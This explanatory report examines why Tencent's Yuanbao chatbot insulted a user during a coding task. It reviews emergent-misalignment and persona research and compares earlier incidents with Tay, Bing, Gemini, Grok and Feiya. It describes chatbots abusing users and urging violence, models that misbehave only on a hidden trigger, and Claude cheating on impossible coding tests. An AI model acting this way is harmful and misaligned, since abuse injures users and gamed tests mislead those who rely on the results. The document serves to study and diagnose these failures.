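Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can change behaviour unrelated to those examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained security holes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

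Wang and colleagues reproduced it. They also had GPT-4o generate wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 examples from each. All these copies misbehaved on a set of 44 unrelated questions, while copies trained on correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank.

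Later experiments found high rates of misalignment in other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, but afterwards over 40% of its answers were misaligned, including some to everyday questions about getting on with other people.

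These results don't transfer directly to Yuanbao, because most of the studies don't count rudeness. Wang and colleagues, for example, looked for malicious intent to harm or control people, or for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, so they probably wouldn't have counted "Get lost".

Domingues and colleagues do measure abusive content separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and compared each model's rate of abuse before (*r*) and after (*r′*) with

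Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.2. Averaged over the datasets, the shift was 0.64 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B. It was only 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B and zero for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models in the test. Matched fine-tunes on good answers barely changed.

Newer models may therefore be more robust, but the zero may also be an artefact of the fine-tuning method, which left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged. Ministral also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score. The test prompts target abusive content, whereas Jianghan only wanted working code. None of the eight models came from Tencent or DeepSeek.

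The effect also depends more on the details of training than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover almost immediately after training on a few good examples and then resisted further training on bad ones. A difference in the length of the training answers largely explained this. After the researchers evened out the lengths, bad examples could misalign the models again and good ones could restore them, over repeated cycles.

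A model with ordinary emergent misalignment would misbehave often and on many subjects. If even one reply in a thousand had gone wrong, Yuanbao's tens of millions of daily users would have received tens of thousands of bad replies a day. They would have noticed, but The Star found no earlier reports of insults. Yuanbao is therefore very unlikely to have had the symptoms described in these papers.

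A hidden form of misalignment fits better. Domingues and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that some attempted cures for misalignment left models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained a trigger. Such a model would be polite to nearly everyone but repeatedly hostile in a conversation that contained the trigger, which is the pattern the two January outbursts suggest. Ordinary training for coding could play a part. Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored zero for general misalignment, but an internal feature that they associate with toxic characters had become more active. It is unknown whether Tencent or DeepSeek had trained a model in a way that had this effect.

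### A change of character

Wang and colleagues also investigated why fine-tuning a model on bad code can make it give bad advice about money. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find 2.1 million features, and picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the fine-tuning. They amplified each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether it would misbehave, then suppressed the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misbehaviour would stop. Ten features had strong effects in both tests.

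The strongest feature responds to toxic speech by unsavoury characters in pretraining text. Several others respond to sarcasm, and one responds to scathing reviews and is associated with words such as "pathetic", "lousy" and "crappy". Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns many characters from human text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the kind of character who would give them, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

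An irritable programmer is one such character. That would explain why the insults, the complaint about wasted time and the order to use a plugin in Yuanbao's January replies all sound like the same person. A stray swear word in an otherwise polite reply would have pointed to a simpler fault.

Researchers at Anthropic published a related method in 2025, persona vectors. As *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) summarises it, they ran a model with instructions to be evil and with instructions to be kind, and compared its internal activity. The vector for a trait is the difference between the two averages:

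v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The Anthropic team found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such vectors far enough to account for emergent misalignment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says developers can also use the vectors for monitoring. Tencent could have built a vector for hostility, replayed Jianghan's conversation and seen at which message the model's activity began to shift along it, but the company has not reported doing so.

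Some evidence suggests that the character exists before the bad training. In an experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt blocked a persona direction throughout fine-tuning. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while blocking a random direction left it at 4.4%. With a more thorough kind of fine-tuning, however, pushing the model away from the direction raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, because the training overcompensated. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer each question afterward.

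Cleaner pretraining doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models, including one with filtered pretraining text and one with extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

The change has been easy to reverse in the cases researchers have tried. Wang and colleagues restored their insecure-code model to almost normal with 120 examples of good code. If Tencent had found a fault of this kind, a small amount of extra training might have fixed it.

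### Tuning for a livelier style

Another possible cause is the personable style that had made people suspect a human author in December. A developer can create such a style by fine-tuning a model on chatty, human-written replies or rewarding it for sounding less like a machine. Both methods move the model away from the bland assistant that post-training normally produces. A slangy, teasing character is closer to a rude one than a formal character is, so this style may narrow the gap between a polite opening and an insulting one.

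Wang and colleagues provide some indirect support. GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by people. The sarcasm features they found in the model also activate when a user requests a sarcastic assistant, and amplifying those features made the model misbehave. But friendliness is different from sarcasm, and none of these experiments produced a hostile model by training it to be warm.

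If style tuning were the main cause, mild rudeness should have been much more common than abuse. People would have posted screenshots of sarcastic or cheeky replies for weeks before anyone read "get lost", and Yuanbao's public comments would have been full of such replies. Instead, the comments attracted attention for their kindness. Style tuning may have made an outburst more likely, and this explanation applies to both code and greetings, but it doesn't explain why Jianghan's chat went wrong when other people's didn't.

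A model can also lose its usual character without any fault in its training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), from research programmes that include Anthropic's fellowship, identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model resembles its default assistant character. The model's position along this direction is "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting and some kinds of ordinary conversation can push it away from the assistant end.

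## Do repeated requests for changes make a chatbot hostile?

In published experiments, ordinary requests for changes have not made chatbots hostile. Some models write increasingly distressed text when a user keeps telling them they are wrong, but they mostly berate themselves, not the user. Even so, something specific to Jianghan's context or set-up probably caused the insults, because two in two hours are far too many to be explained by chance.

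### Two insults in two hours

Everyone using the same version of a chatbot is using the same trained model, but the context differs from chat to chat. The context is therefore the obvious place to look for why Yuanbao insulted Jianghan and almost nobody else.

The earlier calculation for a single user already made chance look very unlikely, and a huge user base doesn't change that. To take some invented figures, suppose 50 million people use the assistant each day and get 20 replies each, and every reply has a 1 in 100 million chance of being an insult, whatever came before it. The expected number of insults is

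50,000,000 × 20 × 10⁻⁸ = 10 a day.

Twenty replies contain 190 possible pairs, so the chance that a particular user gets two insults on the same day is about 190 × (10⁻⁸)², or 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴. Across all users that makes

50,000,000 × 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ a day,

which is one such user in about 2,900 years. Two insults within two hours would be rarer still.

Chance remains a poor explanation even with different figures. If insults were 100 times as common, some user would get two in a day every three or four months, but Yuanbao would also insult 1,000 people every day, and the press would have heard from more than one of them. If every user got 200 replies a day instead of 20, there would be about 105 times as many pairs of replies per user, but the wait for someone to get two insults in a day would still be about 28 years. People who get two insults are also more likely to post about it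 than people who get one, but that matters only if chance gives someone two.

The assumption that insults occur independently has to be dropped. Suppose that ten users a day enter a context where each reply has a 5% chance of being an insult, and that nobody else is ever insulted. If each of them gets 20 replies, they would receive ten insults a day in total on average, the same as before. But about 26% of them would get at least two, so two or three people a day would be insulted more than once.

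The reports do not say whether Yuanbao's two outbursts at Jianghan came in one conversation. If Jianghan opened a new chat between them, the earlier requests and the first insult would no longer have been in the context. A saved preference, a trial version of the model or the same code pasted twice would then be more likely causes.

### Losing the thread

Chatbots become less reliable when a user spreads a task over many messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, such as writing a Python function or solving a word problem, with ten runs per task. Another model played the user and revealed the instruction in pieces, at most one per message. The average score was 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once.

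Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi measured a model's aptitude by its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of a task, and its unreliability by the gap between that score and the 10th percentile. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models tended to guess at missing details early and then build on their own wrong answers. On the coding tasks, DeepSeek R1's score fell from 99.4 to 70.9.

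Restating the requirements only partly helped. GPT-4o averaged 59.1 on four of the tasks when it got the requirements one by one, 76.6 when the simulated user also repeated them all in a final message, and 93.0 with the original instruction. Even at temperature 0, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points.

Newer models have the same problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting up the instruction lowered the score by 0.137 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2.

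Researchers do not fully agree on the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants, and they report a method that recovers much of the lost performance. The distinction would have made little difference to Jianghan, since the user gets the wrong code and has to ask again either way.

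None of these studies counted insults. A model that has lost track of a task writes bad code, which isn't in itself rude. But each failure adds another wrong answer and another correction to the context, and in some models these trigger distressed text.

### Drifting out of character

Microsoft blamed very long chats when its Bing chatbot turned hostile in 2023, so an assistant's character might fade over a long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* tested this directly with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects, and the researchers measured how far the tested model's internal activity had moved from its usual assistant character.

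Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models far from their usual assistant character. Conversations about coding or writing tasks moved them only slightly, within the normal range for an assistant. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to that character. Technical questions and requests to edit or refine earlier work were among the messages that kept a model in character.

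That counts against the idea that repeated revision requests make a chatbot ruder. If the results carry over to Yuanbao, it should have been about as helpful on Jianghan's tenth request for a change as on the first. Other kinds of messages did cause drift, such as accusations that the model was performing a trained routine or requests for writing in a particular voice. Jianghan could have sent something like that between the coding requests, but the published accounts don't show what was sent in between.

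If a model drifted for some other reason, its replies might well resemble Yuanbao's insults. The traits least similar to Llama's default character include "petty", "sarcastic" and "flippant". In another experiment, the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger. It normally gave its name as Qwen, but when they pushed its internal activity away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. This persona was polite, though, and the researchers had to alter the model's activity to produce it.

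They also tested a remedy, activation capping, which stops the model's activity from falling too far along the assistant direction:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity in one layer of the model, v is the assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points along v, and τ is the minimum allowed for that measure. The formula changes h only when ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, adding enough of v to bring it up to τ. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character, without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

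### Continuing a quarrel

Insults in human conversation tend to draw more insults, and language models learn this pattern. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) fed real disputes to ChatGPT 4.0 turn by turn. According to Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, they used five disputes that had escalated and asked for the most plausible response to the latest message. ChatGPT answered with swear words and sarcasm of its own. *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, a statement from the researchers' own institution, Lancaster University, adds that the chatbot would eventually go one step further than the person it was answering.

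ChatGPT was instructed to give the most plausible response, which in a shouting match is often a rude one, so it was arguably doing the task correctly. Jianghan wanted working code and reported not having been rude. This mechanism could therefore explain the first outburst only if the hostility came from somewhere else in the context, such as angry comments in the pasted code.

It could explain the second outburst more easily, because by then the context might have contained the first. A post on Google's developer forum, *LearnLM Becomes Toxic If Its Previous Responses Are Edited to Be Toxic*, describes a user rewriting replies from LearnLM, an experimental Google model, to make them abusive. LearnLM had no way to distinguish the edited replies from its own. It apologised at length when the user expressed surprise at each of the first two fake insults, but when the user accepted the third,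 it told the user to die.

This single conversation can't show whether the third insult or the user's acceptance made the difference. Both would be worth checking in Jianghan's case. A user who ignores an insult and sends the next coding request gives the model less prompting to apologise than one who protests.

The same mechanism makes the first insult harder to explain. If a model continues the tone of its earlier replies, a long coding session of mostly polite, helpful replies should make the next reply polite too.

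### Frustration after repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) report the experiments closest to Jianghan's situation. They gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer, over conversations of three to eight turns. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary questions from real chats. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion.

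Google's Gemma 3 27B did worst. On the impossible puzzles, its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and over 70% of the eight-turn conversations reached at least 5. Some of its replies broke down into capital letters and rows of crying emojis. Google's Gemini models also showed high distress but stayed coherent. In every other model family, including Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen, strong negative emotion appeared less than 1% of the time.

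Soligo and colleagues then changed the conversations to find the cause. When they replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue" or "Okay", Gemma's frustration on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7, so being stuck for many turns was not enough without criticism. When they kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier replies from it, about 14% of replies scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the normal set-up. Seeing its own distressed replies therefore made Gemma's later replies more distressed.

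It therefore matters a lot whether Jianghan's messages were more like "Continue" or "No, that's not right." A request such as "Make the button blue" doesn't criticise anything, but "It still doesn't respond to double-clicks" is a rejection. The reports mention both a broken feature and requests to modify and beautify the code, so Jianghan may well have sent both kinds of message. The man who got the obscene New Year greeting in February had also rejected several images in a row.

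But the distress in these experiments was mostly self-directed. Gemma apologised, gave up and called its own performance abysmal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, "I have wasted your time". Yuanbao instead accused Jianghan of wasting other people's time. In a separate test, another model tried to provoke emotional replies by methods such as threats and dismissal. Gemma's replies had the highest rates of fear, depression and frustration among the models tested, but not of anger.

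A few replies did push back at the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash said it would no longer respond to messages that just said "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Grok 4.1 told a user who kept asking about a rule it could not find to "drop the pretense". These replies are curt but much milder than "get lost", and perhaps fair, since the user in the experiment rejected every answer regardless of its quality. Soligo and colleagues did not test Hunyuan or DeepSeek. Either model could respond to rejection with more hostility, but there is no evidence that it does.

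Post-training seems to determine how a model responds to criticism. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress when continuing the same partly written replies. Post-training lowered the amount in Qwen and OLMo and raised it in Gemma. Further training on only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated puzzle answers, using direct preference optimisation, then cut the share of Gemma's replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of ability.

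The retraining was better at preventing distress spirals than at stopping them. When the retrained model had to continue an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. Telling the original Gemma to stay calm worked less well than retraining. Its average score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. If Yuanbao's model had a similar weakness, a reassuring line in the system prompt would probably not have been enough.

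### Failed code and harsh replies

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity while it failed at programming. They had the model write short stories about characters with 171 different emotions, and used its internal activity on these stories to calculate an "emotion vector" for each emotion, much as other Anthropic researchers had calculated the persona vectors.

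The researchers then gave Claude coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. In one transcript, activity along the "desperate" vector rose as Claude's attempts failed, then fell once it found a trick that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Across seven such tasks, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly amplified it. Amplifying the "calm" vector made Claude cheat less often.

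When a user needed correcting, amplifying the "angry", "desperate" or "afraid" vectors also made Claude harsher, as did suppressing "calm" or "loving". With "calm" strongly suppressed, Claude swore at a user who believed their paintings predicted the future, and told the user in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

Sofroniew and colleagues showed separately that failed code raises desperation and that desperation makes the model abusive, so their work does not establish that the first led to the second in the Yuanbao case. In the coding tasks, the model's usual fault was cheating, and the harshness appeared when researchers directly altered the model's activity. Without such interference, Claude thanked a user for being direct after the user complained that its last answer was useless and a waste of time.

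### The usual response is an apology

Most people who correct a chatbot get an immediate apology. In June 2026, many Chinese social media users joked that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, apologised a hundred times a second and then repeated the same mistake. One summary of its manner was "excellent attitude, zero corrections, will do it again". In one story, Doubao assured a user that cancelling a plane ticket would cost 5% of the price. The fee was 40%, and Doubao apologised and drew up a formal promise of compensation.

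These examples come from Sina's *AI助手豆包认错梗刷屏* (2026), which carries a notice that AI wrote it, so the details may be unreliable. Sina's *AI大模型认错梗刷屏* (2026), which has the same notice, quotes a user who found DeepSeek equally quick to apologise and slow to improve. This is relevant because Yuanbao offers DeepSeek's models. The jokes don't show how often chatbots behave this way, but they are consistent with the low distress scores that Soligo and colleagues found in most model families.

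Apologies can also keep a session going for a long time. After several failures, a chatbot will still apologise and promise that the next version will work, when a person might have given up. Nearly all such sessions pass without abuse, so revision requests alone can't explain Yuanbao's insults.

### Angry text and anger

A language model can write an angry sentence for the same reason it can write one for a character in a novel, and the words alone don't show that anything feels angry. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns they found "functional emotions" because the patterns influence behaviour roughly as an emotion would in a person, but they state that this does not imply subjective experience. Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

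The researchers also found no sign of a mood that persists in the model from one token to the next. The emotion vectors mostly reflect what is relevant to the current stretch of text, although the model can use earlier parts of the context. Any build-up of hostility in Yuanbao would therefore have to come from the text of the conversation so far, rather than from patience that wore down with each request.

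*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the word "functional". It argues that human emotions have variable patterns in the brain, unlike the consistent, separate patterns in Claude. Emotions in animals also reorganise attention, motivation and decision speed, whereas Claude's vectors only change its output. Soligo and colleagues leave the matter open because their tests can't distinguish an internal state from role-play or from habits learned from human text.

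A model's text can also fail to reflect its internal activity. When Sofroniew and colleagues amplified desperation in one coding task, the model cheated while its writing stayed calm and businesslike. Tone is therefore weak evidence of a model's internal state. An insult may not reflect anger, even in the functional sense, and a model may reply politely when something has gone wrong.

### Replaying the conversation

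Tencent could determine whether the requests caused the insults by replaying the logged conversation many times with and without parts of it, as suggested earlier. The replays would need the original model version, system prompt and sampling settings. Changing one thing at a time would also test the other explanations.

| Change to the logged context | Likely cause if insults become rarer |
|---|---|
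| Replace the earlier revision requests with "Continue" | The requests |
| Replace the assistant's earlier remarks but keep its code | The assistant's own wording |
| Strip the comments out of the pasted code | Rude or strange text in the code |
| Remove any saved preferences | An instruction on the account |
| Delete the first insult, then replay the second request | The first insult |

Comparing the full conversation with a new chat containing only the current code and the last request would show whether the long history mattered. If the full conversation produced an insult 1% of the time, 1,000 runs of each would be plenty.

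There is an even quicker way to start. The log contains the insult itself, so Tencent can feed the model the context followed by the insult and read off the probability of each token. For the first hostile token *t*, it would compare

R = P(t | full context) / P(t | context without the revision requests).

An R of 1,000 would mean the requests had made that opening a thousand times as likely, and an R near 1 would mean they had little or no effect. Calculating R takes one pass through the model for each version. But R covers only one insult, so Tencent would still need the repeated runs to catch others.

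Li and colleagues showed that this kind of test works for ordinary mistakes. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged and replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In 237 conversations that had gone badly, they also replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the final result in 63.7% of these conversations, though most single replacements changed nothing. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies barely changed the average effect, so the content of the replies mattered, not just their length.

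Two of their results matter for anyone replaying Jianghan's chat. Removing all the earlier replies made the final answers worse on coding tasks, presumably because this also removed useful work, so the test should keep the code. Repeated runs can also give different results, even at temperature 0. Of 60 influential replacements they tried three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect each time, so a single polite replay would not prove anything.

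A replay also holds the user's messages fixed, so it can't show what Jianghan would have written after better answers, but this doesn't matter for finding out why the model produced an insult at that point. If the model was one of DeepSeek's, outsiders could try the test themselves, since DeepSeek publishes its models for download. They would need the whole conversation from Jianghan and the system prompt from Tencent.

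## What caused other chatbots to insult their users?

Hostile users, bad instructions from the operator and text copied from the web have all caused chatbots to turn abusive. The Yuanbao case most resembles a threatening message from Google's Gemini in November 2024, for which Google gave no specific cause. The resemblance makes Jianghan's account more believable but does little to explain what went wrong.

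### Hostile users

In March 2016 Microsoft put an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users trained it to make racist and sexist remarks, according to NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, an Associated Press story about a later Microsoft chatbot. Users also found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to repeat, so some of its worst posts were their own words. Microsoft took Tay down within a day and apologised. It blamed a coordinated attack by some users and admitted it had overlooked that kind of attack, but didn't describe the weakness they exploited.

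The explanation for Tay's insults fits Yuanbao poorly. Today's assistants normally don't learn while they chat, so abuse from strangers could have affected Jianghan's chat only if the developer had later trained the model on those strangers' conversations. Jianghan also denied having been rude, and Tencent agreed that the user wasn't to blame.

### Long conversations

Microsoft had a different problem in February 2023, when it was testing a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, asked the chatbot about its past mistakes. It denied them, and its replies grew more hostile as O'Brien pressed it to explain itself. It eventually compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, described O'Brien as short and ugly with bad teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking O'Brien to a murder in the 1990s. O'Brien's questions were challenging but not abusive.

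In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, Microsoft wrote that Bing could slip into the wrong tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company suggested that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people wouldn't encounter it.

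The Associated Press found that Bing became defensive after only a handful of questions about its errors, fewer than the threshold of 15. This fits the tone explanation better, because a chatbot can mirror a user's tone after only a message or two.

Microsoft soon limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. Five is well below 15, so Microsoft either wanted a wide margin or had seen trouble start earlier than its first post suggested. Bing also began to end many conversations with a polite refusal, according to an NPR report carried by GBH. Microsoft made both changes at about the same time and published no before-and-after counts, so outsiders can't tell how much the cap helped.

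Microsoft's figures also suggest that a long chat was not enough on its own to produce insults. When it announced the cap, Microsoft wrote that about 1% of chats contained 50 or more messages. If that count includes the chatbot's replies, these chats had at least 25 questions each. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that about a million people had tried the preview. Even if each person had only one chat, roughly 10,000 chats went well past 15 questions, yet Mehdi described the known bad cases as "a handful". Even if there were really 100 times as many, the great majority of very long chats would have passed without abuse.

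This fits the later experiments in which long coding conversations barely moved models from their usual character. Because something besides length has to cause such behavior, the Bing case is weak support for Tencent's February explanation that Yuanbao went wrong while processing a multi-turn conversation.

### Text from other sources

In August 2024 a child in Henan province asked a smartwatch made by the Chinese company Qihoo 360 whether Chinese people were the smartest in the world. The watch answered that Chinese people have small eyes and big faces, that the stupid ones are the stupidest in the world, and that Westerners invented all high technology. It also questioned whether China had invented the compass, gunpowder, papermaking and printing. The watch insulted Chinese people as a whole rather than the child, but nothing in the child's question invited an insult.

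Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, wrote that the answer didn't come from AI in the strict sense and that the watch had taken it from public websites. There are reasons to doubt this. The watch's shopping page advertised an "AI voice support function", and the company has a history of denials about the software on its children's watches, according to China Media Project's *China's AI hallucination challenge* (2024).

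Still, Zhou was probably right about the source. The answer began with "The following is from 360 search", according to VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024). It also included "I admit", which sounds like a person arguing on a forum. If so, a person wrote the insult and the watch repeated it. Qihoo 360 did not name the web page it came from.

The company deleted the offending text and promised to upgrade the watch to an AI version. It also withdrew the watch from sale until the update was ready, according to RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch’s Racist “AI Hallucination”*. Replacing copied answers with generated ones doesn't guarantee politeness, and Zhou conceded that even the latest AI sometimes produces nonsense.

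The chatbot on a watch from another Chinese brand, Little Genius, told a child that Chinese people were the most dishonest in the world. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the manufacturer removed the chatbot, which another company had supplied, after the child's mother complained. The OECD's *Chinese Children’s AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content*, a machine-written entry that also covers a Xiaomi watch, says the makers blamed outside data or unauthorised software on the device.

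Copied text could explain Yuanbao's remark about using an emoji plugin, since a forum user might well have written the same thing. But none of the reports mentions a web search in Jianghan's chat, and Yuanbao would probably have had to copy two rude posts to produce both outbursts.

### The operator's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk at first wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on users.

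Two or three days later, xAI published a much more detailed explanation. A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces the whole statement, and its central passage matches the one quoted by Engadget and the programmer Willison (2025). According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's context. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X.

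xAI ran ablations, removing one instruction at a time to see whether the problem went away, and identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that in its reply, and the last told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Together they made Grok match the spirit of the thread it was replying to, even when earlier posts contained hate speech.

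None of these instructions told Grok to be hateful, and two of the three could appear in any friendly chatbot's system prompt. Tencent had advertised Yuanbao's writing as "more 'human'", so its system prompt could plausibly have included a similar line. But the line about tone did harm in Grok's case by making it amplify extremist posts already in the thread. If Jianghan's messages were polite, the same line should have made Yuanbao polite.

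The statement also describes the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", which is too strong a claim. The instructions triggered the behaviour, but a different model might have followed them without praising Hitler. According to PolitiFact, Grok had already made unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa two months earlier. PolitiFact attributes the repeated problems to both Grok's training material and its instructions.

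Operator instructions probably also contributed to a smaller case in May 2026. A user of Feiya, a Chinese bookkeeping app, told its AI assistant that clothes for the user's father had cost 159 yuan. The assistant recorded the purchase and added that, with that colour, the neighbours might think the user had bought burial clothes, although the user hadn't mentioned a colour. In China, this is a shocking thing to say about a living parent.

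The user asked whether the assistant knew what burial clothes were. It replied, "Who are you trying to curse?" and insisted that the father's blue and white shirt did look like them. When the user objected again, it said that someone too stupid to tell colours apart was bound to waste money on the wrong things. The assistant went from a tasteless joke to a direct insult within three replies, so the escalation didn't require a long conversation.

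The screenshots show the user talking to a version of the assistant labelled 傲娇 (*àojiāo*), a term from comics and animation for a character who acts haughty and prickly to hide affection. A model told to play such a character will tease and scold users, and a small error of judgement is enough for it to go too far. This explanation is an inference, because Feiya didn't blame the character in the reported statements.

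By the end of 6 May the company had given three explanations. Customer service blamed a flaw in the assistant's wording. The company's official account blamed a model "hallucination", the usual term for invented facts, and denied human malice. In a formal apology, the company then blamed its failure to set limits for the model and accepted full responsibility. "Hallucination" fits the blue and white shirt but doesn't explain the contempt. The OECD's *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress* gives the cause only as a "model flaw" and reports that users cancelled memberships.

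Feiya said it had tightened the model's ethical limits and filtering. A journalist then sent the same message to the same character several times and got only mild teasing. That could mean the changes worked, or that the burial joke had always been rare.

### The message from Gemini

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults when it sent a message addressed to "you, human". It called him "a waste of time and resources" and "a burden on society", and ended with "Please die. Please." Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke it. His sister, who was sitting next to him, also saw the message, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*.

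Google told CBS that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that Gemini's message was an example. It said the message had broken its rules and that it had acted to prevent similar ones, but didn't say how. Some people on Reddit suspected that a user had manipulated Gemini into writing the message. CBS asked Google whether that was possible and got no answer.

"Non-sensical" is a poor description of a message that is grammatical, consistent and clearly addressed to the reader. The message may even have been related to the homework. Reddy had been asking how to prevent elder abuse, as Murphy reported for CBS Detroit, and "a burden on society" is something an abuser might say to an old person. The model may have gone from discussing such language to using it. Google has the records to test this idea but did not address it in its statement to CBS.

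### Which case is closest to Yuanbao's?

| Case | Output | User's part | Operator's explanation | Published detail on the cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Racist and sexist posts | Deliberate provocation | Coordinated attack | General cause only | Shutdown |
| Bing, February 2023 | Personal insults to a reporter | Critical questions | Long chats, mirrored tone | Two suspected causes, no test results | Cap of five turns per chat |
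| 360 watch, August 2024 | Insults to Chinese people | A child's innocent question | Old software that copied web pages | Type of source, but not the page | Deletion of the text, new software |
| Gemini, November 2024 | "Please die" to a student | None, according to the student | "Non-sensical" response | None | Unspecified |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Extremist posts in some threads | Accidental return of old instructions | Exact instructions, times, type of test | Removal of the instructions, more testing |
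| Yuanbao, January 2026 | Insults during a coding task | None, according to the user and Tencent | Rare model anomaly | None | Unspecified "optimizations" |
| Feiya, May 2026 | Burial joke, then direct insults | None before the joke | "Hallucination", then weak limits | Little, and nothing on the character | Tighter limits and filtering |

The Yuanbao incident, like the Gemini one, remains unexplained. Both users were doing routine work and denied provoking the chatbot. Both companies confirmed the output but described the fault only in general terms. The insults were also similar, since Gemini called Reddy a waste of time and Yuanbao accused Jianghan of wasting other people's time.

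Jianghan's account is more believable because another large company admitted to something so similar. The similarity is hardly evidence about the cause, though, because two faults that the public can't explain may have different causes. The cases also differ in ways that could matter. Gemini abandoned the homework in a single outburst, whereas Yuanbao insulted Jianghan twice in two hours and kept referring to the code.

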